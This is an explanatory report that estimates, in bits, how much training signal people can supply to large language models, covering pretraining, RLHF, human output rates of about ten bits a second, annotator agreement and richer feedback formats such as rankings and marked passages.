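# How much training signal people can give large AI models, and what it costs

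## What is being compared, and in what units

Training signal is the information that a machine-learning model uses to adjust its behaviour. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get it from three main sources: text that people wrote for other purposes, scores that software computes, and responses that people give to the models themselves. The first two come in enormous quantities, but people's responses are limited because a person can put out only about ten bits of information a second. Measuring these sources in the same units gives rough numerical answers to how much signal people can supply, what it costs, and whether it could ever be the main thing that forms a model.

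The British mathematician Alan Turing considered this problem long before large AI models existed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he asked how to program a computer to converse by typed messages well enough to pass for a person. He guessed that a billion binary digits of storage would be enough, about half of what he thought the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica held. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty workers, writing steadily for fifty years, might finish the job if nothing was thrown away. He concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable". His figures give 1.1 billion digits if the workers write every day of the year (60 workers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits).

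His alternative was to write a much smaller program that could learn, a "child machine", and then educate it. He thought an adult mind comes from its initial state, its education, and its other experience. He hoped the initial state could be simple, like a notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he assumed the education would take about as much work as a human child's.

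Part of that education could use rewards and punishments. The machine would become less likely to repeat whatever came shortly before a punishment, and more likely to repeat whatever led to a reward. Turing had taught one such machine a few things this way. But he noted that if the teacher has no other means of communicating, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the total number of rewards and punishments. He pictured a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" through a game of Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no". So he asked for other, "unemotional" channels. The teacher would use rewards to train the machine to obey orders in some language, then give it orders through these channels, which would greatly reduce the number of rewards needed.

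In those few paragraphs, Turing already set out the main points of the dispute. Writing the behaviour out by hand takes too long, each reward carries very little information, and language carries more, but only to a machine that can already use it. He said almost nothing about "other experience", the category that includes the trillions of words models have since been trained on.

### How developers train a large model, and where people come in

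A language model works on tokens, the words and parts of words that software splits text into. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model makes this prediction repeatedly on a huge body of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the tokens that actually came next become more probable. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure form for the European market, puts the training text for Claude Opus 5 in the form's top bracket, more than 10 trillion tokens. That total includes web pages, code, text that other models wrote, and some data from later training.

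People contribute to pretraining mostly by writing text that wasn't meant for training a model, such as customer manuals and forum replies. Engineers then select and filter these texts, but nobody responds to anything the model does.

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Further training after pretraining is called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, compares two models' responses to the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta, named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, and some facts about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from the Llama 3.1 family by post-training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

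Post-training usually starts with demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. The model trains on them using the same next-token prediction as in pretraining. Lambert gives about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, for the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, and about a million, mostly written by other models, for Tülu 3 in 2024. He concludes that synthetic data has "largely won" at this stage, since strong models now write better answers than most people can at that scale.

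In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This choice is called a preference comparison. Developers use many comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how people would judge answers they haven't seen. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, a penalty keeps the language model near its starting point so that it doesn't drift towards answers the reward model overrates. For counting the training signal, it matters that each answer gets one score, however many tokens it has, and that a comparison establishes only that one answer beat the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the two answers may both be wrong.

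For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected human choices on about 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000, with the reward model scoring the outputs. It is unclear how much of the judging people still do, because developers of the newest models do not publish the proportion of human to AI judgements. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 5 lists selecting preferences, evaluating safety and attacking the model to find its faults as tasks for paid crowd workers. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

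With automated rewards, software does the judging instead of people. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, and the software checks the answer or runs the tests. People supply the problems, reference answers and checking rules, each of which can be reused for any number of attempts. This stage has grown quickly. For DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made the method popular in early 2025, Lambert gives 147,000 hours of processor time for reinforcement learning, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million for pretraining. He expects the share to keep rising. In 2026 several developers went further by training separate specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and using them as teachers for a single final model.

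Turing's language channel also has a counterpart in Anthropic's post-training, which the company describes as aimed at the values in a written document, Claude's constitution. A few people wrote the document, and the training process turns it into a great many corrections.

### The bit, surprise and entropy

This report measures demonstrations, choices and web pages in a common unit, the bit, so that they can be added up. One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true, such as whether a fair coin landed heads or tails.

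When outcomes are not equally likely, the less probable ones carry more information. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, called its surprise. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the surprise of heads is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, and the surprise of tails is −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.32 bits. Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by how often it occurs. For this coin it is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits a toss. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that no code can transmit a long run of these tosses in fewer than about 0.47 bits each, on average.

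Words work in the same way. Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on the" and gives the next word these invented probabilities: 1/2 for "mat", 1/16 for "sofa" and 1/65,536 for "judge". The surprise is 1 bit if the next word is "mat", 4 bits if it is "sofa" and 16 bits if it is "judge". Pretraining lowers the model's average surprise. The amount of surprise depends on who or what is predicting. A reader who knows the sentence by heart has none, and a model halfway through training has more than the same model at the end.

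Measuring in bits also makes Turing's ceiling exact. A signal that can only be reward or punishment carries at most one bit on average, and less if the pupil can partly predict it. A machine that can expect a reward nine times in ten, whatever it does, gets about 0.47 bits from each signal, as with the biased coin. For the child learning a poem, suppose the text has 200 words and each word carries 5 bits of information for someone who knows English, for a total of 1,000 bits. Finding the text would then take at least 1,000 yes-or-no questions on average. Well-chosen questions get "no" half the time, so on these assumed figures the child would receive about 500 blows to learn a poem that can be read aloud in a couple of minutes.

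### Data size, surprise, retention and relevance

A lot of confusion in this subject comes from comparing different kinds of bits. A toy example helps distinguish four quantities that need to be kept separate. Suppose a model trains once through a million tokens, from a vocabulary of 131,072.

The raw size of the data is the number of bits needed to store it without compression. There are 131,072 (2^17) possible tokens, so each token takes 17 bits and the whole text takes 17 million bits.

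The surprise in the data is smaller, because language is predictable. Suppose the untrained model treats every next token as equally likely, which gives 17 bits of surprise per token, and that this falls in a straight line to 4 bits over the first 100,000 tokens and then stays there. The total surprise over training is about 4.65 million bits. Most of this, 4 million bits, would remain on similar text even after training, because it comes from details such as which name the author chose or which day the meeting fell on.

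The model retains still less. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines this quantity by considering every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a fixed limit on computing time. It picks the program with the smallest sum of its own length in bits and the average surprise of the data under it. The length of that program, called epiplexity, measures the structure that an observer with that much computing power can extract. The remaining surprise is noise to that observer. Epiplexity can be estimated quickly from the training curve by adding up the model's surprise above its final level, on the reasoning that this excess is the information that moved from the text into the weights. In the toy case, the excess forms a triangle with an area of ½ × 13 bits × 100,000 tokens, or 650,000 bits (arithmetic). The paper also gives a stricter method, which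 usually produces a lower figure.

They measured this gap on real data by training small models, of up to 160 million parameters (the adjustable weights), on web text, chess games and small pictures. In every case the retained part was a tiny fraction of the total information. The pictures held the most information overall but the least structure, since more than 99 per cent of their information was unpredictable detail in the pixels. A settings file full of randomly generated passwords is a similar case in text, because it contains a lot of unpredictable information and almost nothing to learn.

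Developers care about the part of what a model learns that bears on the wanted behaviour, and no training curve shows that part. Finzi and colleagues say explicitly that their measure counts structure regardless of its content. They do find that more structure sometimes helps. Models that saw the final chess position before the moves had to retain more than models that saw the same games in the usual order. They were later clearly better at judging which side was ahead, though no better at solving chess puzzles. But a model could also retain a million bits about genealogy, none of which would settle whether it should admit a mistake.

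All four quantities apply to human input as well. Random typing contains plenty of surprise but nothing worth retaining. A click that chooses between two answers carries at most one bit, yet it may bear directly on the wanted behaviour. So comparing ten trillion tokens with ten bits a second sets raw size against something close to surprise, which exaggerates the gap by an amount that can't be calculated from those two numbers alone.

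Turing's ceiling applies only to what a teacher transmits, so the pupil can end up knowing more. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, used no human games. It started with the rules and a learning procedure, both short to write down, and became a large network that played better than any person. Finzi and colleagues use it to argue that computation can create usable structure that was not practically available in the input. The number of bits people supply therefore limits how much of a model's behaviour they can specify through that channel, but it is a poor guide to how capable the model can become.

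### What "main developmental input" means

People's responses would be a model's main developmental input if they shaped its abilities and character as these emerged, roughly as Turing's teacher was meant to shape the child machine. Correcting a nearly finished model is a different and much smaller job. Most of what people contribute now is also not a response to the model. People wrote nearly all pretraining text or the text it derives from, but they were not reacting to the model and could not notice what it had misunderstood or adapt the next lesson to it.

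By this standard InstructGPT was a case of correction, because it added tens of thousands of human examples and choices to a model that had already learned language and facts elsewhere. Lambert calls this view of post-training "elicitation", meaning that post-training draws out and amplifies what the model learned in pretraining. Elicitation can still make a large difference. When the Allen Institute for AI redid essentially only the post-training of a small model called OLMoE, the model's average score on common tests rose from 35 to 48. Lambert now thinks the elicitation view will hold only where post-training is light, because reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of the computing used to train frontier models. But that growth has come largely from automated rewards, so models are learning more of their abilities after pretraining without learning much more from people.

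Character may also take less feedback to teach than abilities do. Teaching a model chemistry through yes-or-no responses would take an impractical number of them. Teaching a model that already knows chemistry how to treat a worried customer might take far fewer, since it has plenty of examples of patience and rudeness to draw on and mainly has to be told which to prefer. The claim that people could be the main teachers is therefore weakest for knowledge and skill, and most of the argument over it is about how many bits character requires.

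## How fast a person can put out information

People can supply the bits that shape a model's character only by speaking, typing, clicking or making some other deliberate movement. The best-known estimate of how fast anyone can do this, about 10 bits a second, comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024). They converted existing measurements from almost a century of psychology experiments, typing studies, memory contests and video games into bits.

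### From keystrokes to ten bits a second

The main example is a typist copying English from a handwritten page. An advanced typist manages about 120 words a minute, which is 10 characters a second at 5 characters a word. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits, and the typist would put out nearly 48 bits a second. But English is very predictable, and Shannon's work suggests that a character carries only about 1 bit on average once the reader knows the text before it. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits a second. Typists rely on this predictability too, and they slow down sharply when typing random characters.

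Zheng and Meister count only the differences between actions that matter to the task. In typing, they count which key a person hits, but they treat holding it for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 as noise because the extra millisecond doesn't change the text. They take the entropy of the person's actions and subtract the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. If a typist makes no mistakes, someone with the manuscript can predict every keystroke, so nothing is subtracted. Mistakes make the keystrokes less predictable, which lowers the rate.

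The figure of 1 bit per character is probably slightly low. *Information Theory and Language* describes an experiment by Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii in which 683 people made more than 100,000 guesses at the next character of English texts. Their guesses imply about 1.4 bits per character, or 1.22 if only the best trials count. Neural language models get just above 1. With the human figures, the typist's rate works out to 12 to 14 bits a second.

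Zheng and Meister's other cases use the same method:

| Task | What they counted | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key for whichever lamp lights up | Extra reaction time as the choices increase | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second, 1 bit each | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | Speed and accuracy of the movements | 10–12 |
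| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Following a talk in English | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 characters a second, 1 bit each | 28–45 |
| Recognising drawings of objects | About two objects in half a second | 30–50 |

The estimates in "The Unbearable Slowness of Being", which calls 10 bits a second a speed limit, range from about 5 to 50. The paper treats them as good to within a factor of 2 either way, but some are less certain than that. For the video game StarCraft it gives 10 bits a second in one place and 16.7 in another. For Tetris it gives about 7, but the inputs it lists, 36 possible placements for a piece and 3 to 4 pieces a second, give 16 to 21 (log₂ 36 × 3 to 4). The highest estimates, for reading and recognising objects,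 measure how fast people take information in. Estimates for tasks in which people produce something are much closer to 10.

The senses take in far more than this. Zheng and Meister base their figure of about a billion bits a second on the cones, the cells in the eye that people mostly rely on for everyday vision. A cone's voltage has a range of about 100 millivolts and about 1 millivolt of noise, and it can change about 20 times a second. By a standard formula for noisy channels, each cone can carry about 270 bits a second. One eye has 6 million cones, for a total of about 1.6 billion bits a second. Why people take in roughly a hundred million times more information than they put out is a puzzle for neuroscience. It matters less for training signal, since a model that needs pictures can get them from a camera.

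### Why speech comes out at 39 bits a second

Another widely quoted figure is almost four times as high. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) recorded 170 people reading short texts aloud in 17 languages. The readers averaged 6.63 syllables a second, excluding pauses longer than 150 milliseconds. The researchers used separate collections of written text to calculate how much information a syllable carries in each language, given the syllable before it in the same word. This ranged from 4.8 bits in Basque to 8.0 bits in Vietnamese.

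The information rate is the number of syllables a second multiplied by the bits per syllable. For example, a speaker who produces 6.5 syllables a second at 6 bits each puts out 39 bits a second. People tend to speak more slowly in languages whose syllables carry more information, so information rates vary less between languages than speaking speeds do. The average rate was 39.15 bits a second, with a standard deviation of 5.10.

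Most of the gap between 39 and 10 bits a second comes from how much predictability each method takes into account. Coupé and colleagues ignore everything before the current word, so in "The cat sat on the mat" they count "mat" as if the listener had heard nothing before it. The typing estimate takes into account everything the earlier text helps predict. When Zheng and Meister apply the same 1 bit per character to a talk at 160 words a minute, they get 13 bits a second, only slightly more than for typing. They also point out that the 39 figure still includes much of the redundancy of language. Coupé and colleagues had only word frequencies for several languages, and they suggest using longer contexts as a next step.

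Kamper (2026), in *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*, measured how far the estimated information rate falls when a model predicts words better. On recordings of English audiobooks, a small language model that predicted one word at a time gave 28.07 bits a second. Qwen2.5-3B, a much larger model trained on about 18 trillion tokens, gave 25.26. The audiobooks average about 163 words a minute (arithmetic: 9.4 million words in 960 hours), almost the same pace as the talk that Zheng and Meister put at 13 bits a second. Nearly all of the difference between 13 and 25 therefore comes from the estimated information per word, which is about 5 bits for Zheng and Meister and 9 for Kamper. Kamper gave Qwen a sample of other text before each utterance instead of the preceding pages of the book, so a model with the full context would probably give a lower estimate. Bergey and DeDeo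 also arrive at about 13 bits a second for speech measured in words, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025).

In training, the amount of information speech gives a model depends on how well that model can predict the words. Large models predict English very well, so 13 to 25 bits a second is a more realistic range for speech than 39.

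### Objections to the ten-bit figure

Meister argues in an interview, The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, that slow fingers alone don't explain why typists are slow, because perception runs at about the same rate even when the hands have little to do. The cube solver spent about 5.5 seconds looking and 7.3 seconds turning the faces. If hands were the main constraint, turning should have taken much longer than looking. Memory doesn't seem to be the constraint either, since the card champion took in 17.7 bits a second and still remembered the deck five minutes later.

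One published case suggests a much higher rate, roughly 100 bits a second. In 1970 two researchers described a person who could apparently memorise a random pattern of 10,000 dots in two minutes. Zheng and Meister doubt the claim, partly because nobody has reported a similar result since.

Other critics point to what people do without thinking. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the case for conscious tasks was close to "airtight", but that counting the unconscious control of standing and walking would give a far higher number. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, estimates about 465 bits a second for posture alone, based on 14 groups of joints with 10 possible positions each, checked 10 times a second. But this repeats the mistake of counting the keys on a keyboard,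 because it treats every position as equally likely at every moment. A knee is nearly always close to where it was a tenth of a second ago, so the estimate includes many bits that are not new information.

Meister accepts that he and Zheng measured mostly conscious activity. Neith, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, quotes his reply that faster unconscious processing is possible in principle but that he has seen no evidence for it. The evidence he and Zheng offer is mainly about learning. Kittens raised among vertical stripes saw edges within about 40 degrees of orientation instead of the usual 180, and their brains adapted. Even if they adapted perfectly, they learned only about 2 bits (log₂ 180/40). This is a reasonable answer to the claim that people unconsciously absorb huge amounts of detail, but it is little help in estimating how many bits an unconscious task such as staying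 upright takes.

This disagreement matters little for most training signal. A person who tells a chatbot that its answer was condescending is choosing words consciously, and Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for tasks of that kind. The disagreement matters more for recordings of people walking, which might help to train a robot.

### Would a brain implant or richer media help?

Elon Musk has described his brain-implant company, Neuralink, as a way to communicate faster than fingers allow. Zheng and Meister predict that he would communicate through the implant at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. The devices they cite were slower. A 2021 device decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second, and a 2023 device decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits a second (both rates are calculated here at 1 bit per character).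 These results are impressive for people who are paralysed, but no faster than typing.

Better hardware will raise those numbers, and *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) examines how far. The paper separates three quantities that people often lump together as "bandwidth": how much neural activity the implant can record, which grows with the number of electrodes; how much a computer can decode from the recording; and how much the person actually chooses and confirms as a message. More electrodes reduce decoding errors, and software that guesses the intended word saves the user some selections, so communication gets faster at first. But the person still has to decide what to say next, and extra electrodes may do little to speed that up.

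An implant could also pick up things the person never meant to express. A word may be active in the brain because the person is about to say it, or because they have just read it or decided against it. Jiang argues that such a signal becomes communication only when the person confirms it, which takes time. A developer could in principle train a model on unconfirmed signals, such as brief irritation at a bad answer. This would add bits, but they would be measurements of the person and might not match the judgement they would give after a moment's thought.

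Jiang's paper is an argument, not an experiment. All the existing estimates come from people using their ordinary bodies, and Jiang leaves open the possibility that thought runs faster than these estimates. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist whom Zheng and Meister thank for his comments, told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get past the limit, though he added that nobody really knows why it exists.

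Video and audio are a more ordinary way to get extra signal. "Fine" in a flat voice means something different from "fine" in a warm one, and typing the word loses that difference. But the gain in bits is probably small. Suppose software could distinguish four equally likely tones of voice in each sentence. That would add 2 bits to a 15-word sentence that already carries about 75, at 5 bits a word. Those 2 bits might still be unusually useful, since they could show whether the speaker was pleased.

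### What one person could supply in a year

A working year of 2,000 hours contains 7.2 million seconds. In that time, a person could put out 72 million bits (9 megabytes) at 10 bits a second, or about 280 million bits (35 megabytes) at 39 bits a second. A typist working at 120 words a minute would produce 14.4 million words. These totals are all calculated from the rates.

These are upper limits for a person who answers without pause all year. They also come from people who didn't have to think of what to say. The typist was copying, and the speakers in Coupé and colleagues' study were reading texts they had already practised. Zheng and Meister note that people rarely work at full capacity outside competitions and jobs like professional typing.

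Someone giving feedback to a model also has to read what it wrote. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for people working with AI agents, counts reading time and replying time separately because people read and reply at different speeds. A reviewer who reads a 300-word answer at 30 characters a second and then types a 20-word comment at 120 words a minute spends 50 seconds reading and 10 seconds typing. The comment carries about 100 bits, so the reviewer supplies about 1.7 bits a second, not counting time to think. That works out to 12 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, in a working year. A reviewer who only clicks on the better of two answers supplies far less.

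## How much a ranking, a rating or a written answer tells a model

A click on the better of two answers carries at most one bit, regardless of how long the answers are or how carefully the reviewer read them. Other forms of feedback can carry more, depending on how many different responses a person could give. Someone who ranks K answers picks one of K! possible orders (K × (K − 1) × … × 1), so a ranking carries at most log₂(K!) bits. A rating from 1 to 7 carries at most log₂ 7 bits. For written feedback, the limits below use the typist's figure of about 1 bit per character, or 5 bits per word.

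| Feedback | Ceiling in bits (calculated) | What it leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two answers | 1 | Why it is better, by how much, and whether either is good |
| Ranking four answers | 4.6 | How far apart they are, and whether the best one is good |
| Ranking nine answers | 18.5 | The same |
| Rating one answer from 1 to 7 | 2.8 | Which parts gained or lost marks |
| Rewriting a 15-word sentence | about 75 | What was wrong with the old one |
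| Writing 80 words of criticism | about 400 | What a good answer would look like in full |
| Writing a 300-word answer as a demonstration | about 1,500 | Which features matter, and which other answers would do |

Demonstrations in particular fall short of their ceiling, since a strong model already expects much of the wording of a good answer.

### Rankings and ratings

A ranking of nine answers carries at most 18.5 bits of information. Software can turn it into 36 pairwise comparisons, but that is at most about half a bit per pair, because many of the comparisons follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, for example, then A beats C. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how this affected OpenAI's InstructGPT. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. When the researchers shuffled all the resulting pairs together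 as if they were separate judgements, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, meaning it fitted the training pairs too closely and predicted new ones badly. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in training solved the problem.

Ranking still makes better use of reading time. A reviewer who compares two answers supplies at most half a bit per answer read, while one who ranks nine supplies up to two bits per answer.

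A rating can show that an answer is bad in absolute terms, which a comparison can't. But people use scales differently. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of annotators scored answers in Korean from 1 to 5. They had half an hour of training, a scoring guide and a reference answer. They gave the same score 52.2 per cent of the time and were one point apart 30.7 per cent of the time. They agreed most on the worst answers and least on the best ones. If all five scores are equally common and the disagreements are spread evenly, one person's score gives about half a bit of information, out of a possible 2.3 bits, about the other's (calculated from these figures).

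People may agree more on a yes-or-no question than on a comparison. Annotators for *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) agreed 84 per cent of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, while their agreement score for which of two answers was better was 72 per cent. Some of that difference could be chance, because if nearly every answer is acceptable, two people who approve almost everything will usually agree.

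Training often discards the extra detail in graded preferences. Lambert notes that some early projects asked labellers to grade their preference on an eight-point scale, which can carry up to 3 bits, but then trained the reward model only on which answer was preferred.

### What disagreement does to a comparison

People often disagree about which answer is better, so a real comparison carries much less than one bit. The labellers who trained InstructGPT agreed 72.6 per cent of the time, and recent figures are similar. In *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI test of AI models on professional work, experts compared documents from their own occupation and agreed 71 per cent of the time. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.47 for comparisons of long answers. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance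 and 1 is perfect agreement. If each answer wins half the time, 0.47 works out to about 73 per cent agreement.

At 73 per cent agreement, how much information a choice carries depends on the reasons for the other 27 per cent. If the two answers were equally likely to be the better one, and a choice is wrong with probability e, it carries 1 − H(e) bits. H(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e, so a choice that is wrong half the time carries no information.

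Treating the whole 27 per cent as the error rate leaves 1 − H(0.27), or about 0.16 bits. This calculation is right when one person's choice has to predict another's, as when a paid labeller stands in for a user whose taste is the standard.

But if one answer really is better and both labellers are trying to spot it, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. If they err independently, each with error rate e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement rate of 73 per cent means (1 − e)² + e² = 0.73. This gives an error rate of about 16 per cent, and each choice then carries about 0.36 bits, more than twice the earlier estimate.

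An earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), includes data that can test this. Labellers agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time. On comparisons that several labellers had judged, one labeller agreed with the researchers 72 per cent of the time, and the majority of three agreed with them 77 per cent. If everyone, including the researchers, errs independently about 17 per cent of the time, the expected agreement between the majority and the researchers works out at about 78 per cent. So for summaries, most disagreement does look like independent slips, and 0.36 bits is the better estimate.

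This estimate may even be a little low, because some comparisons are much harder than others. In the same project, agreement ranged from about 65 per cent for the weakest labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85 per cent for the best labellers on the easiest. As an extreme case, suppose 46 per cent of pairs are completely clear and the rest are toss-ups. Agreement is again 73 per cent, but each comparison now gives an average of 0.46 bits to anyone who can tell the clear pairs from the toss-ups.

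Neither calculation works well when people want different things. One reader may prefer a short answer and another a thorough one, without either being mistaken. A choice could then provide a full bit of information about the person who made it and almost none about anyone else.

Published agreement figures can also make labels look cleaner than they are. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes an NVIDIA dataset, reports a kappa of 0.89. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Because they selected for agreement, the 0.89 doesn't show how reliable one labeller is. Using the same kind of kappa, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives 0.39 for an earlier dataset in the same series and 0.27 for another dataset.

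Three people provide more information by judging three different pairs than by all judging the same pair. If each errs 16 per cent of the time, their majority verdict on one pair is wrong about 7 per cent of the time and carries about 0.64 bits. Their judgments of three different pairs would carry about 1.09 bits in total (arithmetic).

### Bits per second

Reading takes up most of a reviewer's time. An average sample in HelpSteer3-Preference has 2,638 characters of conversation followed by two answers of 1,695 characters each, which take about 200 seconds to read in total at 30 characters a second. A comparison worth 0.16 to 0.36 bits therefore provides 0.0008 to 0.0018 bits a second, even if the reviewer decides instantly.

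Measured times can be longer. CH-Wang and colleagues logged an average of 419 seconds for an ordinary comparison of two long answers, which gives 0.0004 to 0.0009 bits a second. These comparisons use between a 5,500th and a 26,000th of the 10 bits a second that people can output. Experts took more than an hour for each comparison in *GDPval*, so the rate was below 0.0001 bits a second.

This suggests that the form of the feedback limits the signal to far less than the person could give. A reviewer forms dozens of opinions while reading but can express them only through one click. The length of the material also lowers the rate, and a well-known experiment shows how much faster people can compare things they can judge at a glance.

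### Teaching a backflip with 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Anyone can recognise a backflip, but it would have been hard to demonstrate one with the robot's body, and it wasn't clear how to write a formula that rewarded the movement.

The robot began by trying out movements. Software cut these into clips of one to two seconds and showed them to a person in pairs. The person picked the clip that looked more like a backflip, called it a tie, or said the two weren't comparable. The reward model then learned to give each clip a score r that fitted the choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

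P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If two clips have equal scores, a person is equally likely to choose either, and if clip A leads by 1 point, the chance of choosing it is 73 per cent. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. The robot practised to raise its predicted score, and its new attempts supplied clips for the next round of comparisons.

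About 900 comparisons were enough to train the robot, and they took less than an hour. If each was a choice between two clips, together they carried at most 900 bits, or about 113 bytes. That is far too little to describe the forces at every joint over time, but the robot learned how to move by practicing, and the person only had to indicate which results were closer to the goal.

In the paper's main experiments, people took three to five seconds per comparison. That is at most 0.2 to 0.33 bits a second, only 30 to 50 times below the human output rate rather than thousands of times. The researchers also found that people compared short clips nearly as fast as single still moments, and that the robot learned significantly more from the clips. Either kind of comparison can give at most one bit, so that limit alone doesn't determine how useful a comparison is.

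How much a model learns from human comparisons also depends on the model's design. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), the same kind of robot learned to do double backflips from 300 human comparisons. Its reward model could take earlier moments into account, which was necessary for counting rotations. The robot failed to learn the movement with a reward model that judged each moment separately.

### Comparing whole groups at once

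People can also give more feedback per minute by judging several things at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that arranges clips of a robot's movements into a tree, with similar movements together. The user picks two groups, moves clips in or out of them, and says which group is better, so each decision produces several preferences.

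Ten people who work with reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes giving feedback with this interface and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs. They supplied 86.7 per cent more preferences with groups, and 10.8 per cent of those preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8 per cent with pairs. Seven of the ten also trained a better robot with groups, though the study was too small for the average improvement to be statistically significant.

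Counting preferences overstates the gain, for the same reason that counting pairs overstates the information in a ranking. A user who accepts two groups suggested by the software and clicks on the better one has made one choice between two options, however many pairs the software derives from it. In simulations where Kompatscher and colleagues allowed every method the same number of preferences, robots trained on groups chosen by software did significantly worse than robots trained on ordinary pairs. Robots trained on groups chosen by a simulated user did slightly better than those trained on pairs, but not significantly. Sorting clips into groups adds information, which may explain why the simulated user's groups worked better than the software's, although the simulated user also had access to the robot's true scores.

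The method depends on people seeing at a glance what several clips have in common, which they can't do with eight long essays. The paper raises doubts about whether its design would scale to language models, and some users found it more tiring than comparing pairs.

### Marking passages and giving reasons

CH-Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test, for text, of whether the feedback format or the person giving the feedback limits the signal. Annotators read pairs of answers that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had written to difficult questions about a document. They chose the better answer, marked passages they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons from a list. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer. The whole task took 455 seconds per pair, only 36 seconds more than choosing alone.

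Reviewers could give far more information in those 36 extra seconds than they gave by choosing an answer. A 500-word answer contains about 125,000 possible passages, so marking one gives up to 17 bits, and ticking four of the 19 available reasons for disliking it adds up to 12. Nine marks on a pair of answers would therefore give about 260 bits, or roughly 7 bits a second over the extra time (arithmetic). The real figure must be lower, since people tend to mark whole phrases and give the same few reasons. Still, the estimate suggests that reviewers had much more to say after reading than a single choice let them express.

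The model then rewrote its own answers, fixing one disliked passage at a time, and trained to prefer each version to the one before. Human judges compared the trained models, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The model trained on these step-by-step revisions scored 1634, against 1465 for the model trained on ordinary comparisons. That gap works out to winning about 73 per cent of the time, although the margin of error was wide.

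Having more pairs explains little of this gain. Marking passages produced about ten training pairs for each one from an ordinary comparison, but when the researchers used equal numbers of both, the score fell only to 1620. The gain seems to come from each pair showing a specific improvement. The experiment can't show how much of that improvement came from people, because the researchers didn't test a version in which the model criticised and rewrote its own answers without human marks.

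An earlier study, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), found a smaller benefit. Workers took about six minutes per question whether they marked the errors in one answer or compared four answers. Judges preferred the model trained on marked errors in 30.5 per cent of cases and the model trained on comparisons in 24.5 per cent, and rated the rest as ties. Training on marked errors did make the model clearly more factual.

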